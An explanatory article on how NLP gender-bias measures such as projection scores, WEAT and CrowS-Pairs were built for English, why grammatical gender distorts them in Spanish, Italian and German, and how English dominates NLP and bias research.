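# Language-specific bias research in natural language processing, and what goes wrong when English is taken as the model

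## How languages mark gender and how NLP measures bias

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, search engines and chatbots. These systems learn from large collections of human writing, and they pick up its associations along with grammar and facts, for instance that nurses are women and engineers are men. Since about 2016, NLP researchers have devised tests that score such associations and methods for lowering the scores, mostly for English. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) surveyed this research in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* and described an "almost exclusive focus on English" in the evaluation of gender bias. They also warned that the techniques may not transfer well to languages such as Spanish, German, Polish and French, because these languages, unlike English,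 give every noun a grammatical gender, including the nouns for tables and bridges.

Whether an English test still measures bias in Spanish depends on how Spanish marks gender and on what exactly the test computes.

### Gendered languages, English, and genderless languages

A Spanish speaker who wants to mention a good nurse has to choose between *la buena enfermera*, for a woman, and *el buen enfermero*, for a man. The article, the adjective and the noun ending all differ. The English phrase "the good nurse" doesn't specify gender. Linguists use the term agreement when articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs change form to match the gender of a noun. In French, the verb can change too, so "he came" is *il est venu* and "she came" is *elle est venue*.

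Grammatical gender sorts all nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine, with which other words must agree. The linguist Greville Corbett, in a text reproduced in *Number of genders* from the online catalogue Grammaticon, calls agreement the "defining characteristic" of gender and requires evidence for gender outside the nouns themselves. By that standard, a pair like *waiter* and *waitress* does not give English a gender system, because the article and adjective are the same in "the tall waiter" and "the tall waitress".

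*FairTranslate* (2025), a test set for English-to-French translation, distinguishes two functions of grammatical gender in French. The first is to link words in a sentence, since every noun imposes its gender on the words that depend on it. The second applies only to nouns for people, such as job titles, whose gender also helps convey the gender of the person. Much of the trouble with bias tests comes from mistaking the first function for the second.

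*Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* sets out the three types of language that psychologists who study language and stereotypes usually work with. German, French and Czech are gendered languages. English and Swedish are "natural gender" languages, where most nouns for people are neutral (*neighbor*) and the pronoun shows the gender (*he*, *she*). In genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish, neither the noun nor the pronoun shows gender, so a speaker who wants to specify it needs a word like "female" or "father". Some linguists call any language without gender agreement genderless, which would include most of English. *Translate With Care* (2025) uses the word more strictly, for languages that also have a single pronoun for everyone, like Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o*. This stricter definition is more useful for bias research because so many English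 tests rely on *he* and *she*.

The boundaries between types of gender system are not sharp. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) adds two mixed types: languages that combine grammatical and natural gender, such as Norwegian and Dutch, and genderless languages with a few traces of gender, such as Basque. The number of languages counted as gendered also depends on how gender is defined. Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a survey for the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), includes languages like English, in which only the pronouns agree in gender. Of its 256 languages, 144 have no gender, 50 have two genders, 26 have three, and 36 have four or more.

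### The sun, the moon and the table

A noun's grammatical gender can be unrelated to its meaning. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) but feminine in German (*die Sonne*), and the word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish (*la luna*) but masculine in German (*der Mond*). The word for "table" is masculine in German (*der Tisch*) and feminine in French (*la table*), and the French word for manliness, *virilité*, is feminine.

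Grammatical gender is only partly arbitrary. The form of a word often predicts its gender. German nouns with the diminutive ending *-chen* are always neuter, which is why *Mädchen*, "girl", is neuter, and most Spanish nouns in *-ión* are feminine. Related languages also agree on gender more than one might guess. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars*, a comparison of nine Indo-European languages, found 58 nouns with the same gender in all nine, among them *ocean* and *volcano* (masculine) and *guitar*, *democracy* and *kitchen* (feminine). Many of the 58 are international words of Greek or Latin origin, so borrowing and common descent probably explain much of the pattern. Bias research needs only the narrower point that the gender of a noun for a lifeless thing corresponds to nobody's gender and therefore cannot serve as evidence of social bias. *ConGA* (2026),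 a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, makes this point.

### Three things called gender

*Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) distinguishes three senses of "gender". Grammatical gender separates Spanish *el sol* ("the sun", masculine) from *la luna* ("the moon", feminine). The gender of a person or animal separates *mother* from *father* or, in the paper's example, *hen* from *rooster*. It is part of the word's meaning, so a system should retain it. Social gender bias is an association between a gender and a role or trait that comes from stereotype or unequal treatment, as when a system completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse".

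A word's grammatical gender, the gender of the person it refers to, and the gender people associate with its meaning can differ. Spanish *persona* ("person") is grammatically feminine even when the person is a man, and German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. The three can also coincide, as in Spanish *enfermera* ("nurse"), a feminine noun that refers to a woman and names a job people expect women to do. In the Spanish text a program learns from, the same articles and endings can therefore reflect all three. They are even harder to separate because Spanish speakers also use masculine plurals like *los enfermeros* for mixed groups, a practice called the masculine generic.

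### Scoring a word along a gender direction

The oldest bias measure works on word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that occur around that word, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

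Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took an embedding of English words from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, and scaled every vector to length 1. They subtracted the vector of *he* from that of *she*, did the same with nine more pairs such as *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, *Mary* and *John*, and looked for the single line that best accounts for the ten differences. One line accounted for most of the variation. They called it the gender direction, *g*. The score of a word *w* is its projection on that line:

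$$\vec{w}\cdot g = \cos(\vec{w}, g)$$

With *g* pointing from *he* towards *she*, a positive score means that a word leans female and a negative score means that it leans male. *Nurse* shows why a geometric measure is useful. In English text, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers mention what is unusual, so a simple count of neighbouring words would make nursing look like a male job. On the line from *he* to *she*, *nurse* is the second most female occupation, after *homemaker*. *Maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* are at the male end.

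To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{direct bias}=\operatorname*{mean}_{w\in N}\,\lvert \vec{w}\cdot g\rvert^{\,c}$$

The exponent *c* sets how strictly the measure counts small leanings. With *c* = 1 and 327 occupations as the neutral words, the result was 0.08. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because two random vectors in 300 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. The scores for individual occupations are better evidence, since they had a rank correlation of 0.51 with ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The ratings came from crowd workers who all lived in the United States.

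The embeddings of 2016 gave each word one fixed vector. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) extends the search for directions to newer models, in which a word's vector changes with its sentence.

### WEAT

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, borrowed a design from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how fast people sort words into paired categories; most people are quicker when female names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For one word *w* the association is

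$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

In their best-known gender test *X* holds eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on), *Y* holds eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa), *A* holds career words such as *executive*, *salary* and *office*, and *B* family words such as *home*, *parents* and *wedding*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *John* has an average cosine of 0.20 with the career words and 0.12 with the family words. Then *s* for *John* is 0.08. If *Amy* has 0.11 and 0.19, her *s* is −0.08. The effect size compares the two groups of names and divides by the spread of all the scores:

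$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The names in English web text gave *d* = 1.81. An earlier draft of the same work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), notes that *d* cannot exceed 2.0, the value for two groups with no overlap and no variation within either. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the test divides the sixteen names into two groups of eight in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger. It was larger in about one case in a thousand.

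The human version of the test gave 0.72, less than half the score for the text. Caliskan and colleagues say the two numbers have different meanings because the "subjects" of WEAT are words, so the gap doesn't show that the text is more than twice as biased as the people. A companion test in the same paper is more persuasive. It scores one English occupation word at a time against female and male words, and for 50 occupations the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015.

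### Comparing two sentences

Later models handle whole sentences, so researchers compare the likelihoods the models assign to them. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns by filling in hidden words, so it can assign a probability to any word given the rest of its sentence. For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), American crowd workers wrote minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the group or gender they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery as surprising from a female astrophysicist, and the second replaces "female" with "male".

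The obvious procedure would be to check which of the two words the model finds likelier. Nangia and colleagues avoided it, since a name like *John* can beat a name like *Shaniqua* merely by being more common. They turned the question round: given the name or the gender, how likely are the words that the sentences share? With *U* for the shared words, *M* for the words that differ and *θ* for the model, the score of a sentence *S* is

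$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u_i\in U}\log P\left(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M, \theta\right)$$

The sentence "John ran into his old football friend" has a partner that replaces *John* and *his* with *Shaniqua* and *her*. For each sentence, the program hides the shared words one at a time, from *ran* to *friend*, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher sum. A model without American stereotypes should score 50%. On the 1,508 pairs, which cover nine kinds of bias, BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%.

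All three models are outdated, but the test is still in use. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the test also works on models that generate text one word at a time, as today's chatbots do, with ordinary log-probabilities in place of the masked ones.

### The neutral word

Each of these measures has a point that counts as unbiased: a projection of 0, a WEAT difference of 0, or a stereotype score of 50%. Treating that point as fair assumes that a word for an occupation or an object should have no link to gender unless society put one there. Bolukbasi and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their set *N* contains words like *flight attendant* and *shoes*, which "by definition" are not specific to any gender. The assumption is unstated in the other two measures, but the usual interpretation of their results depends on *salary* and *football* being neutral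 in the same way.

For English this is a reasonable thing to assume. *Nurse*, *engineer* and *shoe* all take the same article and the same adjectives, so if the vector of *nurse* leans female, the lean must come from what people write about nurses. (They may be writing truthfully about a job that mostly women do. WEAT cannot tell a fair report of an unequal world from a prejudice.)

In Spanish, the effects of grammatical gender on word embeddings can look like bias. *Luna* ("moon") appears after *la* and beside feminine adjectives, as do *madre* ("mother") and *mujer* ("woman"). Since embeddings are built from the words that appear nearby, *luna* can end up closer to the female words even without any stereotype about the moon. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with professions. Bias measures treat any association between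 a profession and a gender as unacceptable, but speakers of gendered languages expect one because many professions have a separate noun for each gender.

It is not obvious what should replace zero as the unbiased score. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) gives two answers. A noun for a thing, such as *agua* ("water", feminine), should still lean toward neither gender in its meaning. For a pair like *doctor* and *doctora*, the masculine form may lean male as long as the feminine form leans female by the same amount. The first answer requires separating meaning from grammar, which the paper attempts by using two directions instead of one.

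### Fairness conclusions

People mostly use these bias measurements to support a conclusion about fairness, whether that a system is biased, that it is less biased than another, or that someone has fixed it.

Caliskan and colleagues concluded from their effect sizes that ordinary English text carries human stereotypes into the systems that learn from it. Nangia and colleagues ranked models and reported that BERT had the lowest bias score. A ranking requires a more accurate measure than a finding of bias does, because small errors can reverse it. On the 262 pairs about gender, BERT scored 58.0% and RoBERTa 57.3%, a difference of about two sentence pairs in RoBERTa's favor. Some rankings now compare languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares the adjectives in machine-written stories about male and female characters. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of adjectives differ more in Spanish, Russian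 and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen-3-8B, the difference appears about the same in both groups of languages. Before calling Llama-3.1-8B more biased in Spanish than in English, a researcher would have to show that grammar does not explain the extra difference.

The choice of measure matters most when researchers claim to have reduced bias. Debiasing is any change to data, vectors or a model that is meant to reduce measured bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased word vectors by subtracting from each neutral word's vector the part that lies along *g*. This makes the word's projection exactly zero by construction, so the score can no longer be used to tell whether the stereotype has gone. For outside evidence, they had crowd workers rate word analogies made with the debiased vectors. These analogies were also in English, and the raters were again in the United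 States.

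## Why most bias research studies English

Bolukbasi, Caliskan, Nangia and their colleagues developed their bias measures on English, and most researchers who adopted those measures also studied English. Most NLP research does the same. Several researchers have tried to calculate how large that majority is, but they counted different things, so their percentages make little sense without knowing how each was counted.

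### The share of English in NLP

Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, estimated that about two thirds of the research at leading NLP conferences deals only with English. The estimate averages earlier counts, including one that Søgaard worked on, and most of them fall between 50% and 90%. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. In 69.4% of these papers, the researchers had tested their methods only on English. Among those on sentiment analysis, which classifies text as favourable or unfavourable, the figure was 100%.

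Older counts vary a great deal with the method. The linguist Emily Bender collected seven of them in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* (The Gradient, 2019). For the 2008 ACL meeting, Bender found English in 63% of studies, while Sabrina Mielke found it in 87% of papers. In Mielke's figures for 2012, English appears in 86% of papers and Chinese in 23%. These add up to more than 100%, so some papers must have been counted under both languages, and the figures do not show how many dealt with English alone.

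The most recent count comes from a study of peer review, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), which used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort 7,906 papers from the 2023 to 2025 reviewing rounds by language. Of these, 6,152 (78%) dealt only with English. Only 350 (4%) dealt with a single other language, including 178 with Chinese, 18 with German and 8 with French. The model classed a paper as English if the abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English test set, so the true share for English may be a little lower. Nothing in the figures suggests that this share is shrinking. The difference between 69% and 78% is not evidence that it has grown, however, because the first figure is a hand count of talks at one conference and the second is a machine count of papers across several.

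### The share of English in bias research

The evidence on bias research is patchier. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers for *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of almost all NLP conference papers, and the proceedings of two conferences, NeurIPS and FAccT, for "gender bias", "gender" or "bias". They kept the papers on gender bias published before June 2021 and added relevant works cited in those papers. They concluded that most of the research looks at one language at a time, usually English or one of a few others with plentiful data, such as Chinese and Spanish.

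Ruder and colleagues found that about 29 of the 461 talks from the same period dealt with fairness or bias. In the ethics track, five of the six papers used only English, but six papers are too few to support a percentage. The overlap between topics is better evidence. Fewer than five of the 461 papers combined any two of fairness, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its output) and work on several languages. Researchers who studied fairness mostly used English, while work on other languages mostly measured accuracy.

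A newer survey covers a narrower subject. Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Queer NLP*, reviewed 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people. They searched the ACL Anthology for words such as "queer", "lesbian" and "transgender", discarded irrelevant results by hand, and added papers they knew of or found elsewhere. English appears in 77% of the 86 papers, German in 17%, Spanish in 11% and French in 7%. (Some papers cover several languages.)

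*Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers, 151 of them on gender bias, but doesn't record which language each paper studied. We therefore can't tell from it how many of the 151 were about English. The papers came from about ten years of NLP, machine-learning and fairness conferences, and Ghosh and Wilson found them by searching for terms such as "AI" or "large language model" together with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". For each paper they recorded which biases it covered, whether it defined bias, how it treated harm, and whether it gave advice for real systems.

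In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) found 106 papers that had appeared by the end of 2024 and whose title or abstract contained a word such as "bias", "fair" or "stereotype" along with "multilingual" or the name of a language. Their selection leaves out research on English alone, so it shows how the remaining work is distributed across languages but not how large the English share is. The papers use 124 bias tests, which break down into 376 single-language tests in 67 languages. Chinese has the most, with 30, followed by Spanish with 28, French and German with 24 each, and Arabic with 20. Indo-European languages account for 64% of the tests. Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, have none.

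The large gendered languages of western Europe are therefore better studied than most of the world's languages, but many of their tests are based on older ones. Of the 106 papers, 35 adapted an existing test, 26 mixed adapted and new material, and 45 built their own. Adapting a test often means translating American stereotypes from English, which causes its own problems.

### What existed first in English

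The usual explanation for the dominance of English is that researchers already have everything they need in it. In August 2019, Bender checked the LRE Map, a register of text collections, labelled examples and language-processing programs, and found 961 resources for English and another 121 for American English, compared with 216 for German, 180 for French and 130 for Spanish. Tests for newer models are no more evenly distributed across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 datasets on the safety of language models, of which 113 were only in English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between languages in safety research was growing, according to a summary in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

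Søgaard doesn't accept a shortage of text as an excuse. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and Søgaard argues that at least the hundred biggest languages have that much, based on an estimate that each has more than two million web pages. A language with two million pages would need an average of 20 kilobytes of usable text per page to reach 40 gigabytes, which seems optimistic for the languages near the bottom of the list. But the argument is sound for Spanish, German and French. Bender counts French among the languages with the most resources and says German and Spanish probably belong there too. A lack of raw text therefore can't explain why so few bias researchers work on these three languages.

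A bias test needs more than raw text, however. Caliskan and colleagues compared their scores with American employment figures, and Bolukbasi and Nangia both relied on crowd workers in the United States. Once those word lists, ratings and sentence pairs were public, other researchers could reuse them with little effort. Someone who wanted a Polish equivalent had to collect all of it again and also decide how to handle nouns with masculine and feminine forms. Ghosh and Wilson found that existing material also influenced the choice of topic. Some researchers in their sample said they studied gender because large labelled datasets exist for it, and that they considered only two genders because the datasets did.

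### Comparison with earlier work

Existing tests also let researchers compare new results with earlier ones. Ruder and colleagues call the typical NLP experiment "square one". It uses a standard model and English data, and its goal is accuracy or a similar score. They argue that researchers tend to depart from it in only one direction at a time.

That caution is reasonable because it makes results easier to interpret. Suppose someone tries a new debiasing method on a new language with a new test, and the bias score barely changes. The method may have failed, the language may have features the method can't handle, or the test may be poor. With English data and a familiar test, only the method is new. Ruder and colleagues grant that keeping to standard models is "in many ways a sensible choice". But fairness research then inherits whatever is peculiar to the standard setup, including its use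 of English.

Work on English also brings more prestige. Søgaard points out that the ACL's online rankings of the best systems for a task use English test data, so a researcher who wants to appear in them has to do well on English. Søgaard also cites a finding by Blasi and colleagues that papers on other languages get fewer citations. Ruder and colleagues found that seven of eight papers that had recently won the ACL's award for lasting influence reported experiments on English only.

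Even research on several languages often starts from English. Researchers commonly train a model on English examples of a task and then test it on languages in which it has seen no examples of that task. Ruder and colleagues note that other starting languages generally work better.

### The language that papers leave out

In the title of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues report human-like biases in semantics derived from "language corpora", but the corpora were English. Papers on other languages rarely have such general titles. In the proceedings of *The 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), 15 of the 35 titles name a language or group of languages other than English. The word "English" appears in only one title, as part of "Nepali-English".

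Bender has campaigned since 2011 for NLP researchers to name the language they study. That year, Bender's list of dos and don'ts for the field advised them to do so "even if it's English". Bender wrote that leaving the name out makes the work falsely appear to apply to any language. In November 2018 Bender complained on Twitter that "natural language" is not a synonym for English, but the advice caught on only in 2019. That year four other researchers independently attached Bender's name to the principle or to versions of it. The wording settled as "always name the language you're working on", and the principle is now known as the Bender rule.

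The rule addresses readers' tendency to take a finding as one about language in general when the title or abstract names no language. A study of Spanish then looks like a special case of something already known, and reviewers rate it as less important. Bender's essay in The Gradient describes this as a feedback loop and lists ways in which English is unusual. English has a standard spelling with spaces between words, a fairly fixed word order, enormous amounts of training text, and few forms for each word. The list doesn't include grammatical gender, but the point about word forms is related. English has one form of *nurse* where Spanish has *enfermero* and *enfermera*, so a researcher who works only on English never has to decide which form a bias test should use.

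Bender calls the rule "the bare minimum", and it can't by itself change which languages people study. Not everyone has adopted it, either. Barkhordar and colleagues checked how well Gemini identified the language a paper studied, and many of its errors came from papers that assumed English without saying so.

### What reviewers ask for

Barkhordar and colleagues asked whether reviewers treat a paper differently because of the language it studies. They call this language-of-study bias, and it can work for or against a paper. In one of their examples, a reviewer wanted a method for Korean tested on Japanese too, although the paper made claims only about Korean. In another, a reviewer praised a paper for covering a neglected language but said little about its methods.

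A reviewer's request for more languages can be fair or unfair depending on the paper. It may be reasonable, for example, if the researchers claim that their method works across languages. The annotators, all with a strong background in NLP, therefore had access to the full paper and the other reviews. At least three of them judged each comment, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because such bias is rare, Barkhordar and colleagues had first used language models to select likely cases, along with some harmless ones. The final set had 529 comments, of which 73 showed negative bias, 17 showed positive bias and 439 showed neither.

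They then tried six language models on the same comments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. According to the first version of the paper, from April 2026, it recognised 59 of the 73 negative comments and wrongly flagged 18 of the 439 harmless ones. Barkhordar and colleagues ran it on all 15,645 reviews of the 7,906 papers:

| Language of the paper | Reviews | Flagged as biased | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
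| English only | 12,125 | 45 | 0.4% |
| One language other than English | 676 | 100 | 14.8% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% |
| "Multilingual", languages not specified | 595 | 2 | 0.3% |

The rate for papers on one language other than English is about 40 times the rate for English when undeserved praise is included. For negative comments alone, the rate is 10.5% for those papers and 0.35% for English, a ratio of about 30. The model flagged 7 of the 36 reviews of papers on German and 4 of the 20 on French, all as negative, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates for either language.

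Of the 73 negative comments that people labelled, 62% demanded that a result hold for other languages, though the paper never claimed it did. 16% dismissed the work as too niche or not really new, 12% questioned the choice of language, and 9% asked for English results as the standard of proof.

False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Gemini wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless comments in the labelled set, and those included deliberately hard cases. That error rate would account for less than a third of the 14.8%. This is only a rough check, because each review contains many comments and so gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

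The definition of bias has a larger effect on the ratio. When a paper tests only English but makes claims about "language models" in general, a reviewer's request for other languages is fair and doesn't count as bias. The same request does count when a paper says it is about Korean, because that paper makes no general claim. The figure of 40 therefore compares only unfair comments. It doesn't show how often reviewers ask for more languages when a paper on English claims too much, which is the request that bias research on English most needs.

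The public reviews also come mostly from accepted papers. Barkhordar and colleagues put the share of unaccepted papers at about 6%. If biased reviews lead to rejections, the true rates are higher than the measured ones. However, they counted comments and did not test whether a biased comment lowers a paper's chances of acceptance.

Negative comments were also more common for new datasets and benchmarks (2.2% of reviews) than for new models (0.7%), and bias research in a new language usually has to begin with a new dataset. This result may partly overlap with the effect of language, because papers on languages other than English may more often present datasets. The rate was very low for papers described as multilingual that don't specify their languages, but the model may have missed languages that appear only in the body of a paper. If the low rate is real, researchers who follow the Bender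 rule by naming a language other than English receive more unfair comments than those who don't specify their languages.

### Growth outside English

Bias research on other languages is increasing. Gamboa and colleagues found that a growing number of papers in the ACL Anthology combine bias terms with "multilingual" or the name of a language other than English in their titles or abstracts. The gender bias workshop received 33 submissions in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, of which it accepted 35 for its 2025 proceedings. The accepted papers include new tests for German, Arabic and Japanese, and research on Italian, Maltese, Farsi, Nepali, Filipino and Norwegian. The organisers highlight the interest in languages that gender bias researchers rarely address.

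These figures show that the volume of work has grown, but the share on English may have stayed the same. The organisers give no language counts for earlier years, and a workshop that welcomes work on other languages will attract more of it than a general conference. Still, 15 of the 35 titles name a language other than English, so English is very unlikely to dominate the workshop as much as it dominates NLP as a whole.

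Surveys of the main conferences also miss some bias research on other languages. Weber and colleagues found that English is much less dominant at meetings in Spain, Italy and Brazil. The Spanish workshop IberLEF ran a contest in detecting "hope speech" (encouraging messages in a hostile setting), with a focus on LGBTQIA+ people. The contest drew 8 papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024. Researchers working on English have barely studied the subject. Part of the imbalance therefore comes from which conferences the surveys cover, but nobody has measured how much.

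### A year without English

Søgaard doubts that the imbalance will correct itself. In a small simulation in the paper, a product starts with 50 users in one group and 5 in another, and each group grows in proportion to how well the product works for it. The gap between the groups widens as more users join. The data are artificial, so the simulation shows only that the smaller group doesn't automatically catch up, but Søgaard sees the same risk in hoping that research on English will eventually benefit speakers of other languages.

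Søgaard therefore borrows three measures from climate policy. The ACL could cap the amount of work on English and let laboratories trade their quotas. It could tax such work through higher conference fees or lower review scores. Or it could ban research on English for a year, modelled on car-free Sundays, with conferences rejecting such papers without review. Søgaard considers the ban the least bureaucratic option and thinks researchers would adapt quickly, because many would only have to report results on different data. Søgaard offers these proposals to start a discussion. Judging by the 78% of papers that studied only English between 2023 and 2025, the conferences did not adopt them.

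Søgaard considers two objections to a ban. The first is that it might hurt doctoral students, who work to shorter deadlines than their professors. Søgaard answers that most students adapt more easily than industrial laboratories do, and that each institution could keep a small allowance for English. The second is that researchers could evade a ban by machine-translating English datasets. Søgaard replies that many languages already have their own datasets, that the community knows the faults of translated ones, and that a ban would do some good even if a few people cheated. This reply is less convincing for bias research. A third of the papers in Gamboa and colleagues' survey adapted existing tests even without a ban, and translating a sentence about a nurse into Spanish requires the translator to choose the nurse's gender.

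## English bias tests on word vectors of gendered languages

An Italian noun for an object can get a score that would count as a gender stereotype in English. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) scored Italian nouns along the line between *lei* ("she") and *lui* ("he"), with positive scores for male. *Zuppa* ("soup", feminine) scored −0.079 and *secolo* ("century", masculine) scored 0.073. In an English embedding, also learned from Wikipedia, *nurse* scored −0.10 and *manager* 0.06. Scores from two embeddings are not strictly comparable, but by the English standard *zuppa* would have a female bias almost as strong as that of *nurse*.

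Embeddings with one fixed vector per word are now outdated, but most of what researchers know about how grammar affects bias scores still comes from them.

### How agreement gets into a word vector

A word's vector reflects its neighbours, and in Italian some of those neighbours must agree with the noun in gender. *Viaggio* ("journey", masculine) appears with *lungo* ("long") and *durato* ("lasted"), while *gita* ("trip", feminine) appears with *lunga* and *durata*. *Donna* ("woman") also takes feminine forms, so it shares many neighbours with *gita* that it does not share with *viaggio*.

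Suppose a program counted only three neighbours: *la* and *il* (the feminine and masculine "the") and *treno* ("train"). With invented counts, *gita* ("trip") might have (8, 0, 6), *viaggio* ("journey") (0, 8, 6) and *donna* ("woman") (10, 0, 0). The cosine between *gita* and *donna* is then 0.80, and the cosine between *gita* and *viaggio* is only 0.36, although *gita* is much closer in meaning to *viaggio*. Real programs use thousands of neighbours, most of which don't show gender, so the effect is weaker but still visible. Gonen and colleagues found that most of the ten words closest to *gita* are feminine and that *viaggio* is not among them. In English, *journey* is one of the ten words closest to *trip*.

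They then measured the effect on 529 pairs of nouns for things in English, Italian and German. In Italian, pairs with the same gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442, and pairs with different genders 0.385. The English translations of the same pairs averaged 0.424 and 0.415, so almost all of the Italian difference comes from grammatical gender, which English lacks. In German, the averages were 0.491 and 0.415, but the English translations also differed, at 0.446 and 0.403, so more than half of the German difference appears in English too, perhaps because German nouns with related meanings often share a gender.

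Spelling can also add gender information to word vectors in some programs. FastText builds a word's vector partly from sequences of letters within the word, so the final *-a* of many feminine nouns can affect the vector directly.

The pattern extends well beyond Italian and German. In *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, Onnis and Lim (2024) compared inanimate nouns with words like "male" and "female" in 26 gendered languages. The nouns were closer to the word that matched their grammatical gender. This held even when they compared nouns with the same meaning across languages, such as Italian *cucchiaio* (masculine), Spanish *cuchara* (feminine) and English *spoon*.

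Agreement might not be the only cause of the gendered lean in noun vectors. The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported that German speakers describe bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives and Spanish speakers with masculine ones, matching the grammatical genders of *Brücke* and *puente*. Another team failed twice to replicate the result. If Boroditsky is right, the female lean of *Brücke* partly reflects what people say about bridges, and removing it from a bias score would be harder to justify.

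Williams, Cotterell and colleagues used Wikipedia text in six languages to test whether the grammatical gender of an inanimate noun is related to the adjectives that describe it (*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, 2021). They reduced every adjective to its dictionary form so that its ending couldn't reveal the noun's gender. The choice of adjective was still related to gender in all six languages. They did not check whether the adjectives followed gender stereotypes.

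A noun's meaning could explain this relationship, since it may influence both the gender and the adjectives. Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, therefore built a model that predicts adjectives from a noun's meaning and gender. They used Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, and calculated how the adjectives would change if the same nouns had another gender. Without a control for meaning, knowing a noun's gender reduced the uncertainty about its adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits, depending on the language. With the control, the reduction was below 0.001 bits in every language, which is statistically detectable but negligible. The result covers common nouns in encyclopedia prose, and informal writing could differ. But it suggests that the word vector for *Brücke* leans female because of *die*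 and the endings of nearby words, and hardly at all because the noun's gender leads Germans to choose adjectives like "elegant" for bridges.

### Career and family words in film subtitles

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, applied WEAT to English, Dutch, German and Spanish to see whether the English results would hold. They first presented the work in 2017. They used film and television subtitles for the same 5,700 documents in each language, about 2.6 to 2.9 million words per language, which is very little text for learning embeddings. They trained ten embeddings for each language and averaged the results.

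Caliskan and colleagues had scored people's names against career and family words. McCurdy and Serbetçi scored the career and family words themselves, comparing each with male words such as *boy* and *father* and female words such as *girl* and *mother*. The words they scored in German and Spanish therefore had grammatical gender. Dutch nouns have gender too, but the genders are common and neuter, which don't correspond to masculine and feminine, so McCurdy and Serbetçi grouped Dutch with English.

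Career words were closer to male words, and family words to female ones, in all four languages. The effect was statistically significant only in English (*d* = 1.6, *p* below 0.01) and Dutch (*d* = 1.0, *p* = 0.03). In German, *d* was 0.85 and *p* was 0.08, and in Spanish *p* was above 0.3.

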